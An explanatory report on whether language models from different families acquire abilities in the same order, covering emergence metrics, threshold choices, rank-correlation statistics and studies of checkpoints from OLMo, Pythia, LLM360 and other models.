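# Do AI capabilities emerge in the same order across different model families?

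## The question and the background it needs

Large language models gain abilities as they are trained, as developers make them larger, and as new versions replace old ones. A model that at first can only continue a sentence plausibly may later translate, do arithmetic or write software. Researchers have asked whether these abilities arrive in the same order in models from different developers, who use different data, network designs and training methods. The answer affects how much anyone can learn about one company's next model by studying another company's existing models.

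Language models can learn to capitalise a word, turning "run" into "RUN", and to translate a Spanish word into English, turning "hola" into "hello". Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested tasks of both kinds on models from four families and found that capitalising generally came before translating. The tasks themselves don't force this order, since neither is a step in the other. A developer whose training text contained a lot of bilingual material and hardly any computer code might produce models that translate before they capitalise. A pair of tasks that two models acquire in opposite orders is called an inversion, and much of the research on this question consists of counting inversions and asking what causes them.

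Several AI developers have safety policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. The tests behind these policies often look for milder abilities that the developers expect to appear first. If abilities appear in a different order in different developers' models, a warning sign that was reliable for one company's models could come too late for another's.

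### How developers make and test models

A language model starts as a mathematical function full of random numbers. According to an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), training adjusts these numbers, called parameters, so that the function becomes more likely to turn an input into the desired output. Programmers choose the adjustment procedure but do not enter facts or rules of grammar, and they find out what the finished model can do by testing it. They also don't specify the order in which abilities appear, so researchers have to measure it.

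The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The loss measures how bad these predictions are, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 4 × 10²² operations. A model with 1 billion parameters needs just as many if it trains on seven trillion tokens. A small model with long training can thus use the same compute as a large model with short training, and there is no reason to assume that the two end up with the same abilities.

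Scaling laws describe how loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute grows. Scores on particular tasks improve less smoothly. CSET gives the example of three-digit addition, which models did poorly until they reached a certain scale, when their scores jumped. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes such jumps to the researcher's choice of metric. Liu and colleagues point out that a scaling law predicts how much a model's predictions will improve with more compute, but not which skills make up that improvement or when each one appears.

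Post-training follows pretraining. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, or problems whose solutions a program can check. This turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. It can also make the model much better in fields the developer chooses, often coding or mathematics.

A training recipe consists of the data mixture, the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimiser (the rule that converts errors into changes to the parameters), the amount of compute and the post-training. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a recipe and differ mainly in size or version. Some researchers use the term more loosely. Liu and colleagues, for example, put Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, into one family, although Amber's training data lean towards ordinary language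 and Crystal's towards code. This difference let them study the effect of the data mixture while much else stayed the same.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can test a checkpoint as they would a finished model, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A checkpoint from pretraining hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so testers commonly show it a few solved examples and let it continue the pattern. Liu and colleagues tested their checkpoints this way on 91 small tasks and accepted an answer only if it exactly matched the expected one.

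### Order within a run, across sizes and across releases

The order in which abilities emerge can mean their order during a single training run, across the different sizes of one model family, or across one company's successive products. Each is a separate sequence and needs its own data.

OpenAI's original GPT (2018) is an early example of a model that gained an ability during a training run. The Windows on Theory blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes how the researchers had the model judge a sentence's sentiment by comparing two possible continuations, "very positive" and "very negative". Performance on this task jumped at some point during a month of training on eight graphics processors.

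Finding this kind of order requires checkpoints that are close together. If two skills both appear between consecutive checkpoints, it is impossible to tell which came first. Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, so consecutive checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart. They could do this because the developers of the four model families they studied (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) publish checkpoints. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish them for their leading models. The evidence on order within a run therefore comes from open models that are small by current standards. The largest in this study has 13 billion parameters.

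To find the order across sizes, a researcher compares finished models from one family and notes the smallest that can do each task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a paper mainly by researchers then at Google, concerned this kind of order. According to CSET, it counted an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Such orders tend to be coarse. Liu and colleagues used OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, so an ability either first appears at one of those three sizes or never appears. Some abilities do not improve with size. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how language models acquire syntax, cites earlier work in which certain abilities stayed level as the model or its dataset grew and others declined. An ability that gets worse with size does not fit naturally into an order across sizes, even if every large model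 has it at some point during training.

The order across releases comes from launch dates and published scores. For the leading companies, this order is most of what outsiders can see. In *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, an early essay on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers), the pseudonymous orthonormal looked for stages across successive, larger GPT models. But a new release usually differs from the last in several ways at once. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as GPT, but OpenAI changed other things too, so comparing the two mixes the effect of size with the effects of those other changes.

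Release records also depend on what people thought to test, and when. CSET notes that asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics with no further training, so people may discover an ability some time after a model's release. Tests of dangerous abilities can also take a long time to build. Researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks (they found little sign that it did).

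Even if all developers' models followed the same order in one of these sequences, they could differ in another. As an invented example, suppose that spelling words in Morse code is simple but rare in the training text, so a network of any size learns it, but only after 600 billion tokens. Suppose also that tracking the characters in a long story is common in the text but demanding, so only networks with at least 5 billion parameters learn it, and they do so after 100 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens will then learn to track characters first and Morse code second. But when finished models are compared by size, Morse code comes first, because a 1-billion-parameter model can spell in it but cannot track the characters. The order within a run would be the reverse of the order across sizes even if every developer reproduced both results.

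The order in which abilities appear across releases also depends on the developer's choices. One company might include Morse code in the post-training of its first product, while another might leave it until the third. Their products would then show different orders even if their models had learned the same skills in the same order during pretraining. Two companies that compete for the same customers may also release the same abilities in the same order even though their pretraining runs look quite different.

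### The grain of comparison

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one item in the order. The smallest possible item is a single question. Two models with the same score can differ widely in which questions they answer correctly. If each answers 60 out of 100 correctly, they may have as few as 20 correctly answered questions in common.

A simple skill, such as forming a plural or naming a country's capital, is a somewhat larger unit. Liu and colleagues wrote 53 tasks of roughly this size and chained them into 38 composite tasks. In one composite, the model must translate a Spanish word into English and then reverse the letters, so "hola" becomes "olleh". The researchers know which operations went into each composite because they built it. They do not claim that the simple tasks match the true units of a model's internal computation.

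Most published comparisons between companies use whole benchmarks, which makes individual skills harder to separate. GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, requires fluency with numbers, multi-step planning and an understanding of ordinary language. Liu and colleagues observe that when a model's score on it stalls, the score doesn't show which skill is missing. One family might be held back by its arithmetic and another by its reading, yet both could reach the same score at the same stage of development. Two families could therefore improve on benchmarks in the same order while acquiring many of the underlying skills in different orders.

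The broadest units are abilities such as autonomous cyber operations, in which an AI agent breaks into computer systems without a person directing each step. The agent has to find a weakness, write a program that exploits it, move from one machine to others and recover when something fails. A model has the whole ability only once it can do every necessary part, and the last part to emerge may differ between families. Measuring such broad abilities takes a lot of work. In the RAND Corporation's biological-weapons experiment, which CSET describes, groups of researchers with and without access to a language model spent hundreds of hours devising plans and scoring them. Few models are tested on that scale, too few to establish much of an order. Safety policies mostly concern these broad abilities, but the most detailed data on order come from narrow tasks involving capital letters, plurals and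 short translations.

### The conjecture of developmental milestones

A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum used by many people who work on AI risk, asked whether AI has "convergently-ordered developmental milestones". The term "developmental milestones" comes from the study of children. The contributor suspected that language models learn syntax before semantics, and that a more detailed order might exist for any fixed dataset. Agents that have a memory and move through simulated spaces might also develop object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, at a regular point in a sequence. The contributor's boldest suggestion was that AI might roughly follow the order seen in crows, humans and other animals until it reached general intelligence. If so, observers could estimate how far off general intelligence was by checking how much of the known sequence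 AI had completed.

There is decent evidence for the syntax half of the first example. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on what language models do, reports that models trained to fill in blanked-out words learn syntactic rules within roughly the first 20% of pretraining. Before that, their predictions resemble plain word frequencies at first, and then the frequencies of word pairs. These findings show when models learn syntax, but not whether they learn semantics later.

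*Language acquisition* (2023) compared language models with children on a series of grammatical stages that starts with simple subject-verb sentences and later includes relative clauses. The models learned the skills in parallel, improving from the first training steps but at different speeds for different skills. If this holds more widely, a milestone in a language model is the point at which a rising score crosses a threshold that researchers chose, and an earlier milestone isn't necessarily a prerequisite for a later one.

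In a note added later to the same post, the contributor came to doubt that the conjecture was useful. The contributor now thought that the order of milestones depends heavily on the kinds of data used in training, and that GPT-4 had no spatial awareness despite its other abilities. The contributor also thought that the field was putting far more effort into ever larger language models than into groups of agents that learn in simulated three-dimensional worlds, so an order drawn from animals and children would be a poor guide to the field's progress.

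That objection weakens the animal sequence more than it weakens the narrower claim that models trained on similar data gain abilities in a similar order. Liu and colleagues tested a claim somewhere between the two, their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that pretraining follows a predictable order across models and data mixtures. The models they chose were trained on different proportions of prose and code, but all of them learn from text, so the results cannot settle whether the order would hold in a system that learned from images or from moving about.

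## What it means for one capability to emerge before another

To decide which of two tasks a model learned first, researchers choose how to score answers and what score counts as having the ability. To compare the orders of two models, they also choose a measure of agreement. Any of these choices can create or hide inversions, where the two models learn a pair of tasks in opposite orders.

### Jumps and crossing points

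*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists the model sizes at which emergent abilities first appear. Scores on a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers jumped from near zero at 13 billion parameters in OpenAI's GPT-3 family and at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA family.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" cautions that the scale at which an ability emerges is not fixed, since better data or a better architecture could lower it. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, Google's PaLM beat guessing with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice that size did not. The order in which abilities emerge stays the same if such improvements lower the required scale by the same factor for every task, but it can change if they help some tasks more than others.

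A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues showed how exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, can produce such jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3% to 59%. When they rescored GPT-3's answers to addition and multiplication problems by the number of token changes needed to correct them, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives one point or none.

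Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match can hide gradual gains, but they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, which also occurred on classification tasks. Later evidence supports them in part. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the turning point remained on two exam-style benchmarks even under continuous metrics, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct choice. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.

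Whether capabilities emerge suddenly or gradually doesn't much matter for their order. A smooth curve that rises from 10% to 90% passes 50% somewhere, just as a sudden jump does. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) proves that a pass-or-fail score can jump however small the steps in the underlying ability are. The ability's place in the order doesn't depend on whether it should still count as emergent, a question raised in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). The choice of metric does affect the order, because it moves the crossing point further for some tasks than for others.

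### How exact match delays a task with several steps

Suppose a model is learning to translate single words and to work out five-step sums, and researchers say a capability has emerged once the model scores at least 80% on the task. If errors in the five steps are independent, the score for the whole sum is the score for one step raised to the fifth power.

| Training tokens | Word translation | One step of the sum | Whole sum, exact match |
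|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 70% | 82% | 37% |
| 200 billion | 82% | 90% | 59% |
| 300 billion | 86% | 93% | 70% |
| 400 billion | 88% | 96% | 82% |

If the researchers give partial credit for each correct step, the sum emerges at 100 billion tokens, before translation. If they require the right total, it emerges at 400 billion tokens, well after translation, even though the model is better at a single step than at translation throughout. This is because scoring 80% on the whole five-step sum requires about 95.6% on each step. Both dates are valid, but they suit different purposes. The later date is the relevant one for someone who needs the total, since four correct steps out of five are of no use to them. The earlier date is more useful for studying how the model learns arithmetic, because most of that learning doesn't show up in the totals.

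The factor by which exact match delays a task depends on how quickly a model's errors shrink, so it can differ between families and distort comparisons between them. Alpay and Alakkad consider a model whose error on each part of an answer falls in proportion to λ^(−α), where λ is a measure of scale and α is the speed of improvement. By their formula, an answer with k parts passes the threshold at a scale k^(1/α) times larger than an answer with one part. For five parts, that is 5 times the scale if α is 1 and 25 times if α is 0.5. The formula is an upper bound, and solving exactly for an 80% threshold gives about 4.6 and 21. A slowly improving family could therefore acquire the five-step sum long after some single-step task, while another family acquires the sum soon after that task or even before it.

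Another test of the idea used a panel of current models. Exact-match scores on answers with several fields stayed near zero until one system passed, while partial-credit scores rose smoothly.

The success rate required for a capability to count as emerged matters more as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it can complete H = ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. At 99% accuracy per step, it can complete 69 steps with a 50% success rate but only 22 with an 80% success rate. The ability to complete a 40-step task has therefore emerged if the required rate is 50%, but not if it is 80%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this kind of calculation to show how small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. It also reports that real models' accuracy per step varies and that they sometimes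 correct their own mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Liu and colleagues define the emergence point in two ways. Let a(t) be a model's accuracy on a task at checkpoint t.

- With an absolute threshold θ, the emergence point is the first t at which a(t) exceeds θ. The value of θ, say 50%, is the same for every model.
- With a relative threshold α, the emergence point is the first t at which a(t) reaches α times the highest accuracy that the same model ever achieves on the task.

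Two models can share an order under one definition but not the other. The next table shows two invented models learning to form plurals and to translate words. The last two columns give the emergence points, in billions of tokens, for an absolute threshold of 50% and a relative threshold of 80% of the best score.

| Model and task | 100 bn | 200 bn | 300 bn | 400 bn | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
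| Model A, plurals | 75% | 88% | 90% | 90% | 100 | 100 |
| Model A, translation | 20% | 55% | 80% | 90% | 200 | 300 |
| Model B, plurals | 40% | 55% | 70% | 95% | 200 | 400 |
| Model B, translation | 30% | 45% | 52% | 52% | 300 | 200 |

Under the absolute threshold, both models learn plurals before translation. Under the relative threshold, Model A still does, but Model B learns translation first. Model B's best translation score is 52%, so it needs only 41.6% to count as having learned the task, which it reaches at 200 billion tokens. Its best plurals score is 95%, so its relative threshold for plurals is 76%, which it reaches later. The absolute order shows which task Model B could first do half the time, while the relative order shows which task it first came close to its best score on.

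Liu and colleagues found much lower agreement between their models with relative thresholds. They suspect this is because a weak model can reach a fraction of its own poor best score early, without any real competence. A relative threshold also depends on when training stops. If further training raised Model B's translation score to 90%, its emergence point would move later in training, even though nothing in the first 200 billion tokens had changed.

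Absolute thresholds have problems too. A threshold of 50% is uninformative on a true-or-false test, because guessing reaches it. If a third of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will never reach 80%, whereas a relative threshold allows for such a ceiling. The choice of threshold can also reverse the order in which capabilities emerge. Suppose a model climbs quickly to 60% on one task and then stalls for a while, but starts later on another task and goes straight to 90%. The first task might then emerge earlier at a threshold of 50% but later at a threshold of 80%.

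Small tests add noise, and some of the tasks that Liu and colleagues used have only 10 or 20 questions. A model that can answer 70% of all questions of a given kind will score at least 80% on about 38% of ten-question tests. If researchers look through many checkpoints and take the first that reaches 80%, they will often pick a lucky one. Liu and colleagues tried one remedy, which is to require the model to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row.

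### From rank correlations to inversions

Once the tasks are listed in order for each model, researchers usually measure the agreement between two lists with a rank correlation. It is 1 if the lists are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

For n tasks without ties, Spearman's rho is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a task's positions in the two lists. Kendall's tau (τ), also without ties, is the number of task pairs in the same order in both lists minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The share of pairs in opposite orders is therefore (1 − τ)/2.

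Suppose one model learns five tasks in the order A, B, C, D, E and another learns them in the order B, A, C, E, D. Two of the ten pairs are inverted, so τ is 0.6; ρ is 0.8. If the second model's order were B, C, A, D, E, two pairs would still be inverted and τ would not change, but ρ would fall to 0.7. This is because ρ depends on the squared distance each task moves, so task A's two-place move lowers it more than two one-place moves would.

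Studies of emergence order often report rho, while inversions are easier to interpret. No exact conversion exists, but there is a good approximation when the data have no ties and are roughly normal (bell-shaped), perhaps after taking logarithms of the emergence points. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give the formulas for large samples. With r as the ordinary correlation between the two sets of normal data,

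r = 2 sin(πρ/6) and τ = (2/π) arcsin(r).

The second formula is Greiner's relation, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) traces to 1909.

Liu and colleagues found an average correlation of ρ = 0.81 with an absolute threshold of 80%. This corresponds to about 19% of task pairs being inverted, meaning that the two lists put them in opposite orders (τ ≈ 0.62). With relative thresholds, the average was roughly ρ = 0.50, which corresponds to about 33% of pairs being inverted (τ ≈ 0.35). Unrelated lists would have 50% inverted. A set of 91 tasks has 4,095 pairs, so there would be about 790 inversions at ρ = 0.81 and 1,340 at ρ = 0.50. Even a correlation of 0.95 would leave about 10% of pairs inverted.

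Xu and colleagues also give limits that hold for large samples whatever the shape of the data, but these are wide. With a rho of 0.81, anywhere from about 6% to 31% of pairs could be inverted, and with a rho of 0.50, anywhere from about 17% to 50%. A researcher who has both lists would do better to count the inversions directly.

### Ties, missing tasks and the choice of tasks

Emergence data contain many ties. With 91 tasks and about 20 checkpoints, several tasks must share a checkpoint, and the simplest tasks may all have emerged by the first one. Suppose that out of 100 pairs of tasks, two models agree on the order of 60 and disagree on 10, and the other 30 are tied in at least one model. The simplest version of tau subtracts the 10 from the 60 and divides by all 100 pairs, which gives 0.5. The conversion formula would turn that into 25% inverted, but only 10% of all pairs are inverted,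 or 14% of the pairs with no tie in either model. Closer checkpoints would break many of the ties, but nobody can tell in advance whether they would reveal agreement or inversions.

Tasks that never emerge have no emergence point, so Liu and colleagues tie them for last place, as if they had all emerged just after training ended. This keeps some real information, since a task that a model never learns does come after those it has learned. But it can also greatly raise the correlation between two models' orders. For example, if the same five of ten tasks never emerge in either model, and the other five emerge in orders with a correlation of exactly zero, rho for all ten tasks is about 0.86, even though the models agree only on which tasks never emerge.

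Which tasks rank last also depends on how long each model trains. The Pythia runs in the study cover 300 billion tokens, while the others cover up to a trillion. A task that a Pythia model would have learned at 500 billion tokens therefore counts as never learned.

The choice of tasks has a similar effect even without ties. The study's tasks range from copying a string of letters to changing a word in some way and then reversing its letters. Almost any language model would learn to copy first, and scores on many of the reversal tasks stayed near zero throughout training. Suppose a test suite has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and every model learns all the easy ones first and all the hard ones last, in a random order within each group. Rho between two such models would be about 0.89, with about a sixth of task pairs inverted.

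A correlation of 0.81 could thus come almost entirely from agreement on broad levels of difficulty, or from moderate agreement throughout the list. Researchers can distinguish these cases by computing the correlation separately among tasks of similar difficulty. The result would also be more useful for predicting which of two similarly difficult abilities a new model will gain first.

### Three strengths of the claim

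The weak form of the claim that models share an emergence order is only that their orders agree more than chance would produce. This is easy to satisfy. For unrelated lists of n tasks, the variance of rho is 1/(n − 1), as Xu and colleagues note. With 91 tasks and no ties, any correlation above about 0.21 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. At 0.21, two models would still learn about 43% of task pairs in opposite orders, so using one model to predict which of two tasks the other learns first would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

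The medium form is that models share a partial order, meaning that some pairs of tasks come in the same order in every model while the order of other pairs can vary. For example, all models might learn to form plurals before they learn to write plurals in capitals, but differ on whether they learn plurals before the capitals of countries. This claim needs a list of the fixed pairs, which any new model could then disprove. The list also has to be longer than chance would explain. If ten models learned 91 tasks in random orders, they would still all agree on about 8 of the 4,095 pairs. Related models would agree on more, so ten models from four families provide less evidence than ten models from ten families. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that models share a partial order, but they test this by checking whether the rank correlation between models is higher than chance, which is the weak form.

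In the strong form, every model learns the tasks in the same order, so rho and tau both equal 1, and one genuine inversion refutes it. In a long list of tasks, some will emerge so close together that random differences between two runs of the same recipe could swap them. The strong form is more likely to hold for a few tasks that emerge far apart, such as copying a word, translating it and solving a three-step arithmetic problem.

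## The order of skills during pretraining

Liu and colleagues published a study of 91 small tasks in April 2026, the most direct test so far of whether models from different families learn skills in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.81, but it falls to about 0.5 under relative thresholds, so it matters a good deal which tasks the models agree on.

### The tasks and the models

Some of the 53 simple tasks require copying a string of letters such as "gTpigTHK" or giving the last letter of a sentence. Others require a plural, a French word, a country's currency, the answer to a sum or a fact from a short passage. The researchers also adapted tests from a 1976 kit for measuring human cognition, including one that involves memorising 30 word-number pairs. The 38 composite tasks chain operations on a single word.

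Liu and colleagues chose tasks easy enough for a model with a billion parameters to learn eventually. Their models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters and no post-training. The results therefore cover only the early part of what a modern model learns, and none of the tasks resembles writing a program or planning a project.

The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. The text describes nine models, which make the 36 pairs reported in the appendix, but the main results include a tenth model, Pythia 2.8B, and so have 45 pairs. This matters little, since leaving that model out only moves the average from 0.81 to 0.82. The appendix correlations also cover between 93 and 107 tasks per pair, although the study has only 91. Some tasks may be counted twice, because the published learning curves include combined scores, such as one for all pronoun questions, alongside separate scores for easy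 and hard ones. The paper also gives the gap between checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens are 50 billion apart.

### A similar order in four families

Copying emerged first. Simple pronoun questions and changes between upper and lower case also came early, followed by plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic, the harder reasoning tasks and many composite tasks came late.

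The correlations between pairs of models range from 0.64 to 0.93. By the approximation in the previous section, this means that between 11% and 27% of task pairs are inverted. All 45 correlations are far above chance, so the weak form of the claim holds for these models and tasks.

Belonging to the same family makes almost no difference to how similar two models' skill orders are. The published correlations average 0.82 for two models from the same family and 0.81 for two models from different families. Size matters more. OLMo-2 1B correlates more strongly with Pythia 1.4B, from another developer (0.92), than with the larger OLMo-2 13B (0.72). The lowest correlation in the study is between OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 410M, the largest and smallest models.

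Amber and Crystal have the same developer and size but different data mixtures. The orders in which they learn skills have a correlation of 0.87, with about 16% of skill pairs inverted. Crystal, which has more code in its data, has a slightly higher correlation with OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B (0.92 each) than with Amber. So a change of data within one family disturbed the order at least as much as some changes of developer did.

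Part of the agreement comes from tasks that neither model learned, which tie for last place. The most likely examples are the 12 composite tasks that require spelling a whole word backwards. If neither model learned these 12 and the two learned the other 79 in unrelated orders, their correlation would still be 0.34. With these 12 tied for last, a correlation of 0.81 over all 91 tasks would mean about 0.71 over the other 79. If 30 tasks were tied for last, it would mean only about 0.39 over the remaining 61.

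The smaller models probably failed to learn many tasks. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tested models with 254 million parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens, on simple tasks from the same study. They found only 17 tasks on which any version of their model reached 80%. Two small models may therefore agree largely because they fail at the same tasks, which would also help explain why models of similar size agree best.

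The overall result holds under some other definitions. With a threshold of 50%, the average correlation rises to 0.86. If a model has to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row, which guards against lucky scores on short tests, the average is 0.79.

### Composites and their components

Liu and colleagues also predicted that a composite task would not emerge before its components. This held in 54 of 76 cases. The composite emerged before one component in 19 cases, which they call weak inversions, and before both in three cases, which they call strong inversions. They don't explain how 38 composites produced 76 cases.

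The 71% success rate probably overstates the support for the prediction. A composite that never emerges can't come before its components, so the reversal tasks count as successes whatever the model has learned. If they make up the same share of the 76 cases as of the 38 composites, the prediction held in about 30 of the other 52 cases. A composite that emerges at the same checkpoint as its components also counts as a success.

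The inversions may also be misleading. All three strong ones involve naming a first letter. When researchers test this skill alone, the model sees a phrase such as "the cat went up the tree" and has to answer "t". In the composites, it takes the first letter of a single word, which may be easier. A model could therefore pass the composite before the standalone test without having skipped a skill the composite requires.

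For each task, Liu and colleagues also averaged a model's internal activity just before it gave a correct answer, which produces a list of numbers called a function vector. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves. The researchers used this similarity to predict the curve of a composite task they had left out from the curves of the other tasks. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When the researchers used only the simple tasks, the average error rose from about 10 percentage points to 24, so composites evidently have something in common that can't be seen in the simple tasks alone.

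However, the researchers predicted a missing curve for OLMo-2 7B using vectors and other curves from the same model. Using OLMo-2's curves to predict when Pythia will learn a task would be a harder test, and a more relevant one for anyone hoping to learn about one company's model from another's.

### Why relative thresholds lower the agreement

With a relative threshold, the average correlation is 0.53 if a task counts as emerged when the model reaches half of its best score, and 0.50 if the cutoff is 80%. The lowest correlation, between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B, is about 0.08, which is indistinguishable from chance.

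Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement under a relative threshold to weak models, which can come close to their own low best scores early. They add that a stronger model may never meet the same criterion. That can't be right as stated, because any model that reaches its best score has also reached 80% of it. The explanation about weak models can be tested by comparing models of similar strength, which should still agree under a relative threshold if differences in strength fully explain the disagreement.

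| Pair of models | Absolute, 80% | Relative, 50% of best | Relative, 80% of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-2 13B | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Amber and Crystal | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Model strength clearly affects agreement. The lowest correlations are between the largest OLMo-2 model and the small Pythia models, while two small Pythia models still agree with each other. But agreement also falls between models of similar strength. For OLMo-2 7B and 13B, the share of inverted pairs rises from about 11% to between 24% and 30%. Amber and Crystal, which have the same size and the same amount of training in the study, lose about as much agreement.

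The treatment of unlearned tasks could explain much of the rest. An absolute threshold ties these tasks for last place, while a relative threshold scatters them through the list. If a model never gets more than 5% on a translation task with 178 questions, it reaches 80% of that score with eight correct answers, so the task's position depends on a few lucky guesses. If so, the models' actual agreement lies between the relative figure and the higher absolute figure.

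For a task that a model eventually masters, the two definitions hardly differ, because 80% of a nearly perfect score is nearly 80%. The drop must therefore come mostly from tasks that at least one of the two models never masters. Liu and colleagues don't report the correlation among tasks that both models master, which would show how much of the order is really shared.

### Other architectures in the first few billion tokens

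All the models in that study are Transformers, the design behind most language models, in which the processing of each token can draw directly on every earlier token. The study's checkpoints are also too widely spaced to show most of what happens in the first few billion tokens. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines this early period in Transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. These two process text in sequence and carry forward a compressed summary of what came before.

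The researchers trained 18 models for the study, six for each of three architectures. Matching models saw the same text in the same order, and the researchers saved 73 checkpoints from each model. They also included published Transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints.

The study compares language models with n-gram statistics, which predict a word from how often it follows the few words before it. A unigram probability is the word's overall frequency. A bigram probability takes the preceding word into account, and a 5-gram probability takes the preceding four into account. Michaelov and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to more than 110,000 words in ordinary sentences with those words' n-gram probabilities in the training text.

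In every architecture, the predictions first came to resemble unigram probabilities, then bigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones weakened. The researchers divide this into three phases:

- In the first, the influence of word frequency rises sharply.
- In the second, it falls while the influence of 5-grams grows.
- In the third, both settle down.

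Early in training, the models also began to favour words related in meaning to the preceding text, and they continued to do so. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the specially trained models correlated at 0.93 or above, even across architectures.

The timing of the phases was less consistent than their order. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 sizes entered them later than the smaller.

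This is the main evidence that a common order extends beyond Transformers, and it is narrow. The Mamba and RWKV models have only 130 million and 169 million parameters and trained on about 2 billion tokens. The phases describe how models predict words, not which tasks they can do, so the result doesn't show whether Mamba would learn plurals before translation. The phases also run from statistics that can be estimated from little text to ones that need much more, so it is hard to see how a model could have gone through them in reverse.

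Copying strings is closer to a skill in the usual sense, and it also begins in this period. Transformers copy with the help of induction, an attention pattern that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what followed it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that a simpler pattern, which attends to the previous token, appears first. In the Pythia models, the simpler pattern had reached about ten times its baseline after 1.07 billion tokens, when the models still did almost no copying. By the next checkpoint, both induction and copying had risen sharply. The simpler pattern came first in seven sets of public checkpoints from three model families.

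This is one of the fixed pairs that the medium form of the claim requires, though one member is part of the mechanism rather than an ability a user would notice. The same work found that Pythia 70M later lost much of its induction, with the strength of the pattern falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A list of when skills first appear leaves out such losses.

### Grammar

Research on grammar found signs of a shared order before anyone tested a wide range of skills. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 grammatical challenges of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has a correct sentence and one with an error, and the model passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability.

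Choshen and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on each of 67 challenges at a given checkpoint and correlated the results with another model's. A high correlation means the two models tend to do better on the same challenges at that stage. When they compared two sizes of GPT-2 at points where both predicted text equally well, the correlation was above 0.9. Correlations with finished models trained elsewhere, including an older recurrent network, were between 0.6 and 0.8.

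The correlation was highest when two models had similar average accuracy, whatever their design. The small GPT-2 models resembled the recurrent network more than they resembled the large GPT-2, just as OLMo-2 1B resembles Pythia 1.4B more than it resembles the larger OLMo-2 model. Different training texts lowered the correlation more than different random starting values did, but this effect shrank as training went on.

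Models with equal scores have not necessarily learned the same things. Choshen and colleagues compared GPT-2 with simple 5-gram models and found that the two were not most alike when their average accuracy was the same. They concluded that neural language models share tendencies that other kinds of model may not have, and warned that future designs with very different tendencies might learn in a different order.

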